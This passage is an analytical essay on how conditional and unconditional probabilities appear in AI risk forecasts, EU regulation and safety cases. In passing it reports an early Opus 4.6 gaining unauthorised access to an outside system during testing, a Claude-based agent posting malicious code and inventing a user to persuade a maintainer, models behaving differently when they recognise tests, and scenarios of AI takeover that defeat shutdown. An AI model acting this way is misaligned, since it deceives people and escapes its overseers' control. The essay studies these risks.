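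That reassurance was weaker than it seemed. In January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this and three similar incidents. Anthropic missed the January incident in an earlier search and discovered it only in August, while collecting records to share with METR. It then found no others as serious among roughly 481 million records. The incident happened in testing, so METR's statement about public use was still correct, but both METR and Anthropic had judged the model without knowing about it.

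Anthropic responded to some of METR's concerns in later reports. In April it wrote that its monitoring and its tests for misalignment had improved since Opus 4.6, but it also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. In August it listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Outsiders have had varying freedom to review that August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not, and its comments led only to minor changes. For METR's November review of the section on automated research, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit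 Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request outside reviews since April, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not requested one of the August report.

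## What forecasts of AI catastrophe are conditional on

Anthropic calls the risk from its models "low" or "very low" without giving a probability, but some researchers have put numbers on AI catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated a probability of about 5% that AI systems seeking power for themselves would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By this he means, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the catastrophe into six steps. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

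| Step | Probability if the earlier steps are true | Probability of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
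| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A system counts for the first step only if it beats the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The 65% comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which the report does not discuss. He expects incentives to be strong because many tasks seem to need planning, but leaves a 20% chance that collections of narrow systems would do just as well.

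He found the third step the hardest to judge. Developers pick systems that behave well in tests, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' goals. But training hard against visible power-seeking may help a lot, and tests may reveal most problems before release.

If the third step is true, developers are probably building systems that are dangerous but tempting to use. Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to use them and the others to feel pressure to follow. He gives the fifth step 40% because a trillion dollars of damage would still be far from the end of human control. By one estimate he cites, Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. At the last step, he leaves a 5% chance that the future would go well even with AI systems in charge. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps.

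### Why the 5% is not a conditional conclusion

All but the first of these probabilities are conditional, so it would be easy to mistake the result for a conditional conclusion. But Carlsmith gave every condition a probability too, and the multiplication removes the "if":

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The mould toxin panel had no probability for its assumption about the drying method. Carlsmith would be in the same position if he had declined to judge one of his steps. His figures also show how much the answer would change if he assumed some steps instead of judging them:

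| Steps assumed to be true | Probability of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 1 and 2 | 10% |
| 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 1 to 4 | 38% |
| 1 to 5 | 95% |

All six rows express the same beliefs. Quoting the 38% without its condition overstates Carlsmith's estimate more than sevenfold. Readers can also use the table to update the estimate. Someone who thinks progress since 2021 has made the first step practically certain, but otherwise agrees with him, should raise it to 8%.

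Carlsmith also avoids the range that the toxin panel left officials with, because he defines his event as all six steps happening. Cases where any step fails therefore add zero to its probability. The drawback is that this event is narrower than the one people worry about.

### What the 5% takes for granted

AI systems could seize power even if one of the steps were false. Carlsmith mentions that someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. He therefore calls his estimate a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and says he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases. This implies a probability of about 1–2% that a catastrophe happens if at least one step fails. He calls the addition "especially unprincipled", but it is the kind of rough judgement that EFSA asks for. Leaving it out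 would have meant assuming that the list of steps was complete.

His 5% leaves out the risk that people use AI to take power themselves and the risk that AI systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power, so it is not an estimate of the total risk from AI. The flame retardant panel similarly limited its answer to effects other than tumours.

Multiplying the probabilities also requires a person to judge the fifth step as if the first four had already happened. People can get this wrong, a mistake that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Learning that dangerous systems were in use and had done a trillion dollars of damage would change many of a person's other beliefs, and someone who only imagines it may change too few. People may also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the product. Six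 steps at 61% each give about 5%, while six at 86% give about 40% and six at 46% give about 1%.

Carlsmith lists these problems himself, but answers that an argument with fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong together. He redid the estimate with three steps (65% × 35% × 20%) and again got about 5%, though he admits that he was by then used to thinking in six steps. When he tried low and high values for the original steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

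Some of the steps are not well-defined in EFSA's sense, because no study could settle whether incentives are "strong" or whether one system is "much harder" to build than another. Carlsmith concedes that his wording is too loose for a prediction market. He considers the overall outcome, permanent human disempowerment by 2070, less ambiguous, so his final probability has a clearer meaning than some of the probabilities he multiplied to get it.

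He also notes that most people he discusses these questions with are unusually worried about AI, and that very specific visions of the future tend to be wrong. He tried to allow for both "hazily". EFSA would probably count this as general conditionality, which affects every assessment, though few assessors describe it so frankly.

### A date that assumes the milestone arrives

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability often contain an easily overlooked condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, conducted that April and May, of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The milestone they forecast was a commercial AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks,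 at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The institute first asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median answer was 80% in both groups. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it would. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and a 75% probability by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. The institute's heading gives the median forecast as "by 2050", and the condition appears only in the text below.

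To remove the condition, treat the experts' median answers as one person's forecast. The probability of the milestone by 2050 is then 80% × 50%, or 40%, so it is less likely than not by that date. The unconditional median is the year by which the probability reaches 50% when the chance that the milestone never comes this century is included. If q is the probability that it comes before 2100, this is the year by which the conditional forecast reaches 50% / q. For q = 80% that is 62.5%, halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises evenly between those years, the median moves as follows:

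| Probability that the milestone comes before 2100 | Unconditional median |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2050 |
| 90% | 2053 |
| 80% (the panel's median) | 2057–58 |
| 70% | 2063 |
| 67% | 2065 |
| 60% | Between 2065 and 2100 |
| Below 50% | After 2100, or never |

The panel's actual unconditional median could differ by some years, because the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. But this condition does little harm, because the institute published the condition's probability and anyone can use it to estimate the unconditional median.

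The dates also depend on what the panel knew in spring 2026. When the survey opened, the best AI model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four fifths of the expected increase had already happened. If the experts also underestimated progress toward the later milestone, their dates are too late.

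### Christiano's "high risk"

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave a far more urgent forecast in November 2026. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. He opened his first Hinton Lecture in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and that even Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military.

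This definition is fairly clear, but "high risk" could mean almost anything. Christiano gave more detail later in the lecture and in an interview that Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, published the following week:

| Period | Condition | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | AI development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Three years | Governments slow it down | Lower, but still "exceptionally high" |
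| One year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| One year | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much | "Significantly more than" 10% |

Christiano says without condition that the risk is high, but the only number he attached to that claim is conditional. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives a different condition, that AI companies fail to take "proactive steps". A company could take such steps by improving its safety tests without slowing down at all, and readers of EconoTimes might then conclude that the estimate of about 50% no longer applied.

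The one-year figure is also less precise than it seems. Christiano told Patel that the risk was "more like 10% than 1%", which is a statement about orders of magnitude. In terms of ratios, any figure above about 3.2% is closer to 10% than to 1%. That includes the 4% he gave as his all-things-considered estimate for one year when he joined the board, along with 15% over three years. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, treats the statement as an estimate of 10%, so the headline may have more than doubled Christiano's estimate.

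A change of condition can easily go unnoticed when two forecasts give the same odds. Fortune (2023) quotes Christiano as saying there might be "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. That forecast assumed that human-level AI had arrived and set no date. His 50-50 estimate from 2026 also has to account for the possibility that sufficiently powerful AI does not arrive within three years. On that point he has become much more pessimistic.

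### The reasoning behind the forecast

In his interview with Patel, Christiano said there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He thinks AI companies are automating their own research, which could make AI progress much faster. He also thinks people would quite probably lose control of the systems at some point during such rapid progress.

Part of the reason is how companies train their models. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his and Geoffrey Hinton's argument that training rewards a model for high scores rather than for helping people. As an example, Christiano described a safety evaluation in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a task, then invented another user to persuade a human maintainer that this was acceptable. The incident is good evidence that a model may deceive people to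 finish a task, but much weaker evidence that models would cooperate in taking over a country.

The forecast depends on assumptions about the pace of progress, safety work and policy. The assumption about pace is that automated research will speed up AI development enough to overcome constraints such as a shortage of computing power. Constantin reports that hundreds of recent mathematical results by AI systems and METR's findings at Anthropic had influenced Christiano. Both support the view that progress is fast, but they do not establish how long it would keep accelerating.

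According to Patel's summary, Christiano gives no single current safety approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will find a solution while improving themselves. If a takeover within a year requires superintelligence, and people have an even chance of losing control of it, the risk without a slowdown is 1/3 × 1/2, or about 17%, which fits "significantly more than 10%". This calculation is only a reconstruction, because several approaches together might work better than any one alone.

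The assumptions about policy are more complicated because Christiano doubts that slowing down would be easy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's worry that thieves could steal the models, or the methods behind them, while their developer held them back for safety. Christiano also doubts that companies and governments would notice in time that something was going wrong. Constantin reports that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, which he thinks would take months, possibly up to a year.

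### Whether a forecast includes the response

A 10% forecast could mean the risk if everyone ignores the warning or the risk after governments have done what they can. Carlsmith's estimate takes possible responses into account. He keeps the fourth step down to 65% partly because smaller accidents might lead people to act in time, and the fifth down to 40% partly because the world might "get its act together" after a disaster. He mentions product recalls, new laws, international agreements and bans, and notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to build less nuclear power.

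Christiano's even-odds estimate does not account for a slowdown. His one-year figure seems to include the possibility of one, because he said the risk would be higher if developers went full speed ahead. Forecasters who include a response must also judge whether it would work. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano argued in his second lecture that an AI system could recruit human allies and confuse the public about who was to blame, so that a government's attempt to shut it down might fail.

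Let f be the risk at full speed, g the probability that someone slows development in time, and w the probability that the slowdown prevents a takeover that would otherwise have happened. The overall risk is then

f × (1 − g × w)

With f at 50%, an overall risk of 15% requires g × w to be 70%, so g and w must each be at least 70%. That is hard to reconcile with Christiano's doubts about security and shutdowns. He may have become more worried after giving the 15%, or he may have meant the 50% only roughly. If he published g and w, people could see whether he was hopeful about governments or about what a slowdown would achieve.

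In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he would be surprised if AI could not come close to taking over AI research by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down", and that his timelines would lengthen if companies or governments acted. He also distinguishes between the time until AI has a given ability, the time until people can no longer change course, and the time until everyone is dead. Action by companies or governments could delay these by different amounts.

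### One number or an "if"

Carlsmith argues that all-things-considered probabilities communicate a view better than phrases like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. He also argues that people bet on the future through their actions even when they refuse to make forecasts. Another advantage of unconditional forecasts is that events can test them. If governments slow AI development in 2027, nobody will ever find out whether Christiano's conditional forecast of even odds was right.

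Critics in Knight's tradition would reply that nobody has a solid basis for such a number. Carlsmith's estimate is unstable, as he discloses, which gives them some support. Forecasters can also agree on a number while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Suppose one thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving and would certainly take over, while another is certain it will arrive but thinks it has a 10% chance of taking over. Both would put the probability of a takeover at 10%, but fast progress should alarm the first much more than the second.

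Conditional questions can distinguish between these views. METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate and how society would change in several hypothetical scenarios (METR, 2025). One aim was to find out where the experts disagreed most.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence, uses a condition to direct attention to policy. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) says that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like" current methods or understanding, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it. Governments can learn from this claim what would have to change, which they can't learn from Hinton's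 "10% chance" of extinction in 20 years, a figure the paper quotes. But "anything like" is vague, so if superintelligence arrived and did no harm, MIRI could say that the methods had changed enough for the condition not to apply.

Yudkowsky co-wrote that claim and has also criticized long chains of conditional probabilities. The two positions are compatible because MIRI asks readers to imagine one condition, not five in a row. But his point that people imagine conditions badly also applies to a single condition, especially one as far from experience as superintelligence.

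The public may also overlook the condition, as it did with melamine. Wells's subheading is "AI will probably kill most of us, a top AI researcher said". Christiano had given even odds of a takeover, not of most people dying, and only if development went as fast as possible. He did say that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely cause can have a probability below 50%. If AI has a 30% probability of killing someone and no other cause exceeds 25%, that person will probably die of something else.

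Whether a single overall forecast or a set of conditional ones is more useful depends on who is asking. A family deciding whether to worry cannot influence AI companies, so it needs one number that accounts for what companies and governments might do. OpenAI's board needs separate estimates of the risk if the company slows down and if it does not. An overall forecast averages the two, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each choice is, so it partly depends on a prediction of the board's own decision. If the forecaster gives a low number because they expect the board to be careful, and the board becomes less careful in response, publishing the forecast will have helped make it wrong.

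Christiano faces this problem directly because he sits on the Foundation's safety committee. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. The most useful number for people at those companies would be the risk after a pause, but the closest he came to giving one was "exceptionally high".

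## An AI risk claim written by EFSA's rules

A single statement can contain both a probability and its conditions. Suppose a developer announces that "model M is safe to release", and a regulator asks outside assessors to rewrite the claim by EFSA's rules. The model, the assessors and all the numbers are illustrative.

### A question that someone could settle

The assessors first drop the word "safe", because deciding how much harm is acceptable is the regulator's job. They also have to name a harm, so they ask whether, in the 12 months after M's release, a cyberattack will cause more than $1 billion in damage by using a security flaw that M found or attack code that M wrote.

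The question is well-defined because someone with M's complete logs, the attackers' computers and the victims' accounts could answer it with certainty. It covers only one harm, so biological weapons, or sabotage by M itself, would need separate questions.

The question also counts attacks that the same criminals could have carried out with another model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes absolute claims, such as "M is acceptably safe for this purpose", from marginal ones, such as "M is at least as safe as the previous version". A marginal question would be more useful to a regulator if similar models were already on sale. But it would be harder to settle, because nobody can observe the same year both with and without M.

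### How the assessors reach 2%

Benford and colleagues describe a "logic model", which derives a yes/no answer from the answers to several other yes/no questions. In an "and" model, the final answer is yes only if every other answer is yes. M's assessors use one for the main route to harm:

| Question | Main uncertainty | Illustrative probability if the earlier answers are yes |
|---|---|---|
| Can M find or exploit a serious enough flaw? | Skilled users may get more out of M than the testers did | 50% |
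| Will attackers get past M's safeguards and use it? | How many groups will try, and how hard | 20% |
| Will an attack succeed before defenders fix the flaw? | How quickly companies install fixes | 30% |
| Will the damage exceed $1 billion? | How far the attack will spread | 50% |

Multiplying these gives 1.5%. The same harm could also happen by other routes, such as a thief stealing the notes of a security company that had legitimately used M to find a flaw. The assessors give all such routes together a probability of 0.5%. One route is enough to cause the harm, so this part is an "or" model. If the routes are independent, the probability of harm by at least one of them is 1.99%, which the assessors round to 2%.

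### What they leave out

M may behave differently in use from how it behaved in tests. Someone may steal its weights, the numbers that a developer sets by training and that anyone with enough computers can use to run the model. The developer may also have withheld something from the assessors. The assessors try to estimate how probable each of these is and fail, so they document them by EFSA's list:

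| | Behaviour in use | Theft of the weights | The developer's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Whether attackers get past the safeguards | Whether attackers get past the safeguards, and what M can do | Every step |
| Cause | M may recognise tests and act differently in them | The assessors do not know who will try to break in, or how | The assessors saw only what the developer gave them |
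| Effect | M may help attackers more often than it did in the tests | Thieves could remove the safeguards and retrain M | A missing result could change any of the probabilities |
| Why they could not quantify it | They have no reliable way to tell when M recognises a test | They could not inspect the developer's security | They cannot tell what is missing |
| Assumption | In use, M gives real help with at most 1 in 100 requests for help with an attack | Nobody steals the weights within 12 months | The developer has disclosed everything relevant |
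| Possible remedy | Compare the tests with samples of real use | Hire a team to attempt a break-in | Give inspectors the same access as staff |

In the tests, M gave real help with 1 in 200 such requests. If the assessors had assumed exactly the same rate in use, their assumption about behaviour would almost certainly have been false, and the regulator would have learned nothing from the 2%. So they allowed for twice that rate, and chose their 20% for the safeguards accordingly. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to simplifications in safety arguments, which need only be "true enough" for the decision at hand.

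The finished statement (with illustrative figures) might read:

> There is a 2% probability that a cyberattack using a flaw M found or code M wrote will cause more than $1 billion in damage within 12 months of M's release, provided that M gives real help with at most 1 in 100 requests for help with an attack, that nobody steals its weights, and that the developer has disclosed everything relevant. The assessors could not judge how probable these assumptions are, and they give no estimate of the risk if any assumption is false.

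### What a regulator can do with it

The regulator can make its own judgement of the assumptions and put it into the formula for turning a conditional probability into an unconditional one:

| Regulator's probability that all three assumptions are true | Probability of the harm (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| At least 99% | 1.98% to 2.98% |
| At least 97% (for example, each at least 99%) | 1.94% to 4.94% |
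| At least 90% | 1.8% to 11.8% |
| No judgement | 0% to 100% |

If the regulator will accept a risk of up to 5%, it needs to be at least about 97% sure (0.95 / 0.98) that all three assumptions are true. If its limit is 1%, it doesn't need to assess the assumptions, because the risk is 2% even if they are all true.

EFSA's officials often know less than the scientists about what the scientists left out. An AI regulator may be better informed. An intelligence service probably knows more than outside assessors about who wants to steal M, and a regulator with legal powers can demand documents that the assessors never saw.

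A reviewer could also send the assessors back to do more work, because their own figures limit how much some of the unquantified uncertainties could raise the estimate. If M is fully capable of such an attack and its safeguards fail completely, the first two probabilities in the chain are 100%. The chain then gives 30% × 50% = 15%, and the other routes bring the total to at most 15.5%. The assessors could therefore have reported "at most 15.5%, if the developer has disclosed everything relevant", without any assumption about theft or behaviour in use. This calculation treats the last two probabilities as fixed, but more attackers would probably raise them, so the true limit is somewhat higher.

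The regulator can use the same calculation to decide what to check first. If it is 99% sure of the developer's information and knows nothing about the other two assumptions, the risk is at most 0.99 × 15.5% + 1%, or about 16%. If it is instead 99% sure of the other two and knows nothing about the information, the risk could be almost anything. So it should send inspectors to the developer before it pays for a break-in test.

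### When "inconclusive" would be better

As with the mould toxin, the conditional figure is worth reporting only if someone can check the assumptions or make them true. If the developer refuses to admit inspectors, and nobody can sample real use until after the release, the assessors should report that they cannot answer the question and explain why. If they reported a conditional 2% instead, the regulator might think the missing checks were a formality. Barrett and colleagues, who study what decision-makers need to understand before they deploy an AI system, observe that it may be useful to know that a very advanced system cannot be understood.

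If the assessors have evidence that an assumption is false, they should pick a different assumption or use the evidence to include the uncertainty in their probability, rather than call the result inconclusive.

### What the EU's code requires

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has a provision close to EFSA's rule. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. Before putting such a model on the market, a developer that has signed the code writes a report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify accepting the model's risks and state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer must update the report.

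The AI Office can let a developer deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the developer must still send the conditions in an interim report without delay. The developer must normally also update the report every six months for its most capable models, so M's assessors would have to review their 12-month forecast halfway through.

A condition under Measure 7.2 concerns something that might go wrong later, whereas an EFSA assumption may already be false on the day of the report. Theft of M's weights would fit both. A gap between M's behaviour in tests and in use would exist from the start, so a developer might not think of it as a condition under which the justification "would no longer" hold. Under the code, developers mostly deal with such doubts through a safety margin, which must account for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities and safeguards that someone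 might get around. They must also explain their assumptions about how people will use the model.

The code is much less strict than EFSA about numbers. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they may do it in words, and the code's examples include "moderate" and "unlikely". A developer could therefore list M's three conditions without giving the 2%, and the AI Office would have no number to put into the formula.

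The developer also decides whether its own model's risks are acceptable, and it may release the model only if it decides they are. A finding of "inconclusive" would therefore oblige it to restrict the model, add safeguards or assess the risks again. Like the rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, this requirement makes developers act when they are in doubt. But it also gives them a reason to write a conditional conclusion when "inconclusive" would be more accurate.

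A company can partly separate its risk assessors from its decision-makers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the code about who manages risk. One way to comply is to put risk assessment under an executive who does not also run research or product development. This separation is weaker than EFSA's, since both groups still work for the company that wants to sell the model.

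### How far the EU can check the conditions

The code is voluntary, and ITPro reported that Meta declined to sign it, citing "legal uncertainties". But the EU's AI Act binds everyone who sells such models in the EU, and signing the code is one way to comply with it. The Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now demand information, get access to models for testing, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In September, a Commission spokesman said it could also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

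These powers bear directly on M's assumptions. Rules that the Commission adopted in July allow it to test models through an API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model (Sorainen, 2026). These requests can look like ordinary customer traffic, which might make it harder for M to recognise a test. The AI Office can also ask for anything the developer has withheld. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

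*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their risk assessments in response. In an open letter described in the same newsletter, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them. METR relied on such declarations when it evaluated GPT-5.

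Checking requires staff, and the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit alone. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the enforcement team the EU presented in July 2026 has 38.

### Safety cases and their defeaters

Engineers began much earlier to write down what safety claims depend on. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

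Authors of safety cases also record "defeaters", which are doubts about some part of the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe three types, all of which could apply to M:

| Type of defeater | What it challenges | Example for M |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | A log shows M writing code for a real attack |
| Undermining | The evidence | The testers had little experience of hacking |
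| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | M refused the testers only because it recognised a test |

People writing a good safety case try to resolve every defeater and then judge whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. M's three unquantified uncertainties would be among those doubts.

Barrett and colleagues work through a claim that a developer can take a model offline within seven days of detecting a new type of attack. They split the response into three activities, such as following an emergency protocol. The claim follows only if staff carry out the activities one after another without delay, so they state this assumption as a separate claim that reviewers can challenge. In an ordinary report, it would probably have gone unstated. They also record a defeater, evidence that staff will not follow the protocol under pressure.

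They then asked how confident one would have to be in each part. For a fragment of a safety case with only seven parts, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each part, because 5% total doubt divided among seven parts leaves about 0.7% for each. The same arithmetic applies to M's regulator and its three assumptions. Independent arguments for the same claim can reduce the problem, because one can fail without invalidating the others.

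Many practitioners distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite a study that interviewed 19 people who work with safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantifying confidence, and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone can reduce qualitative evidence to a single figure. The inventors of the method that Barrett and colleagues used agree that the absolute figures mean little. They recommend using them only for comparisons, such as finding which part of an argument most needs work. M's regulator can also use its figures for comparison. It would still find that it should check the developer's information first, even if the invented probabilities changed greatly.

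Research on safety cases also measures how much a piece of evidence supports an assumption, by taking the probability of the assumption after seeing the evidence and subtracting its probability before. Suppose the regulator is 80% sure that M behaves in use as the assessors assumed, and M then passes another 10,000 tests run by the developer. If M would have passed them whether or not the assumption is true, the regulator should still be 80% sure. If a sample of real conversations instead gives a result 20 times more probable if the assumption is true than if it is false, the odds rise from 4 to 80, and the probability from 80% to almost 99%. A developer with a limited budget should therefore collect the conversations.

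Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what a company has already decided to do. They think existing work on AI is at risk of this because its main argument for a finished model's safety is that tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, with testing as only one step. They therefore want developers to start the safety case when they start building the model and to maintain it until they retire the model. M's statement has the weakness they describe, since the assessors saw M only when it was finished. If the assessors had been involved earlier, they could have asked for a training method that made M less likely to recognise tests, and might not have needed the assumption.

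A company that builds a product on M needs to know M's conditions to assess its own product, but Barrett and colleagues found in 2026 that leading developers do not publish safety cases that their customers could build on. Barrett and colleagues tried their own approach on an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. Examining the simplifications in a safety argument led them to change the system and the decision as well as the document.

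### An assumption that restates the conclusion

A developer could make M's risk look tiny by assuming that M never helps an attacker. The claim would then be that M will not help anyone cause a billion-dollar attack, provided that it does not help anyone attack, which safety engineers would call circular. In the formula, the conditional probability falls to zero, so the risk lies between zero and the probability that the assumption is false. That probability is almost what the regulator wanted to know.

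The best reply is that a regulator can detect such assumptions by asking whether the harm could still happen if the assumption were true, and whether anyone could discover that the assumption is false before the harm occurs. The assumption about M's behaviour passes both checks, because attackers can still succeed if M helps with 1 in 100 requests, and the developer can measure the rate every month.

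The assumption about the developer's information is worse. "Everything relevant" means everything that would have changed the assessors' figures, so they are close to assuming that their figures are right. They should have named the information they assume they received, such as the results of every cybersecurity test since training began and a list of all security incidents in the past year, so that an inspector could check the assumption.

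### Too many conditions

A developer might add so many conditions that its claim is true whatever happens. EFSA's rules do not fully prevent this, because the Guidance's glossary defines an unquantified uncertainty as one that assessors are unable to include "or choose not to include".

Developers have some reason to keep the list of conditions short, because each extra condition raises the upper bound on M's risk and makes the claim less useful to them. With three conditions that are each at least 99% probable, M's risk is at most 4.9%. With ten it is at most 11.8%, and with 50 it is at most 51%, so a regulator with a limit of 5% would reject the longer lists. The EU's code removes this reason because it doesn't require anyone to give the conditions a probability, and a long list may even protect the developer from blame when something goes wrong.

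Regulators can also refuse to accept conditions that the developer controls. The developer should instead promise not to weaken M's safeguards, with a penalty for breaking that promise, so that assessors can concentrate on what the developer cannot guarantee. The developer cannot guarantee that nobody will steal the weights, for example, but it can promise specific protections and let inspectors test them.

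### Readers who forget the "if"

Newspapers often left out the condition when they reported EFSA's melamine scenario, and they would probably leave out M's condition too. EFSA advises communicators to describe the most important sources of uncertainty in the message itself. This helps people who read the message, but a journalist can still leave the uncertainty out of the headline.

It is safer to publish a number that stays true without its condition. If the regulator judges the assumptions at least 90% likely to hold, it can announce a risk of "no more than 12%" and leave the conditional 2% to the technical report. A headline that shortens the announcement then does little damage. If the regulator cannot make that judgement, it should say first that the assessors could not judge whether M is secure, because 2% on its own would mislead.

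The official who signs the decision needs a fuller understanding than the public does. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers write a personal statement of what they do and do not understand about a system, and back it up by showing that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, M's regulator might have to explain what would happen to the 2% if someone stole the weights. Barrett and colleagues have designed such tests, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown how well they work.

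### Unknown unknowns in a young field

EFSA does not require its panels to say that they may have missed something, but M's assessors should say so. People who assess AI models have only a few years of experience, with systems that change every few months, so they are more likely than toxicologists to have overlooked something important.

The assessors could give this warning in words, but a regulator could do better by checking how often past assessments were overturned. The EU's code already requires developers to consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when they set their safety margins. Suppose the AI Office reviews 40 earlier reports and finds that, in four of them, something nobody had listed overturned the conclusions within a year. M's regulator could treat "no such surprise" as a fourth assumption, with a probability of about 90%. With the other three at 99% each,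 the joint probability is at least 87% and the risk is between 1.7% and 14.7%. The upper figure is very cautious, because it assumes that every surprise leads to a billion-dollar attack.

Such a record would take time to build. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would fall under it, so even with an update every six months, the AI Office would receive perhaps 10 to 30 reports a year on their leading models. Older models may also be a poor guide to newer ones. Until then, the regulator could approve M for three months at a time instead of twelve, so that the assessors have to reassess it before much has changed.
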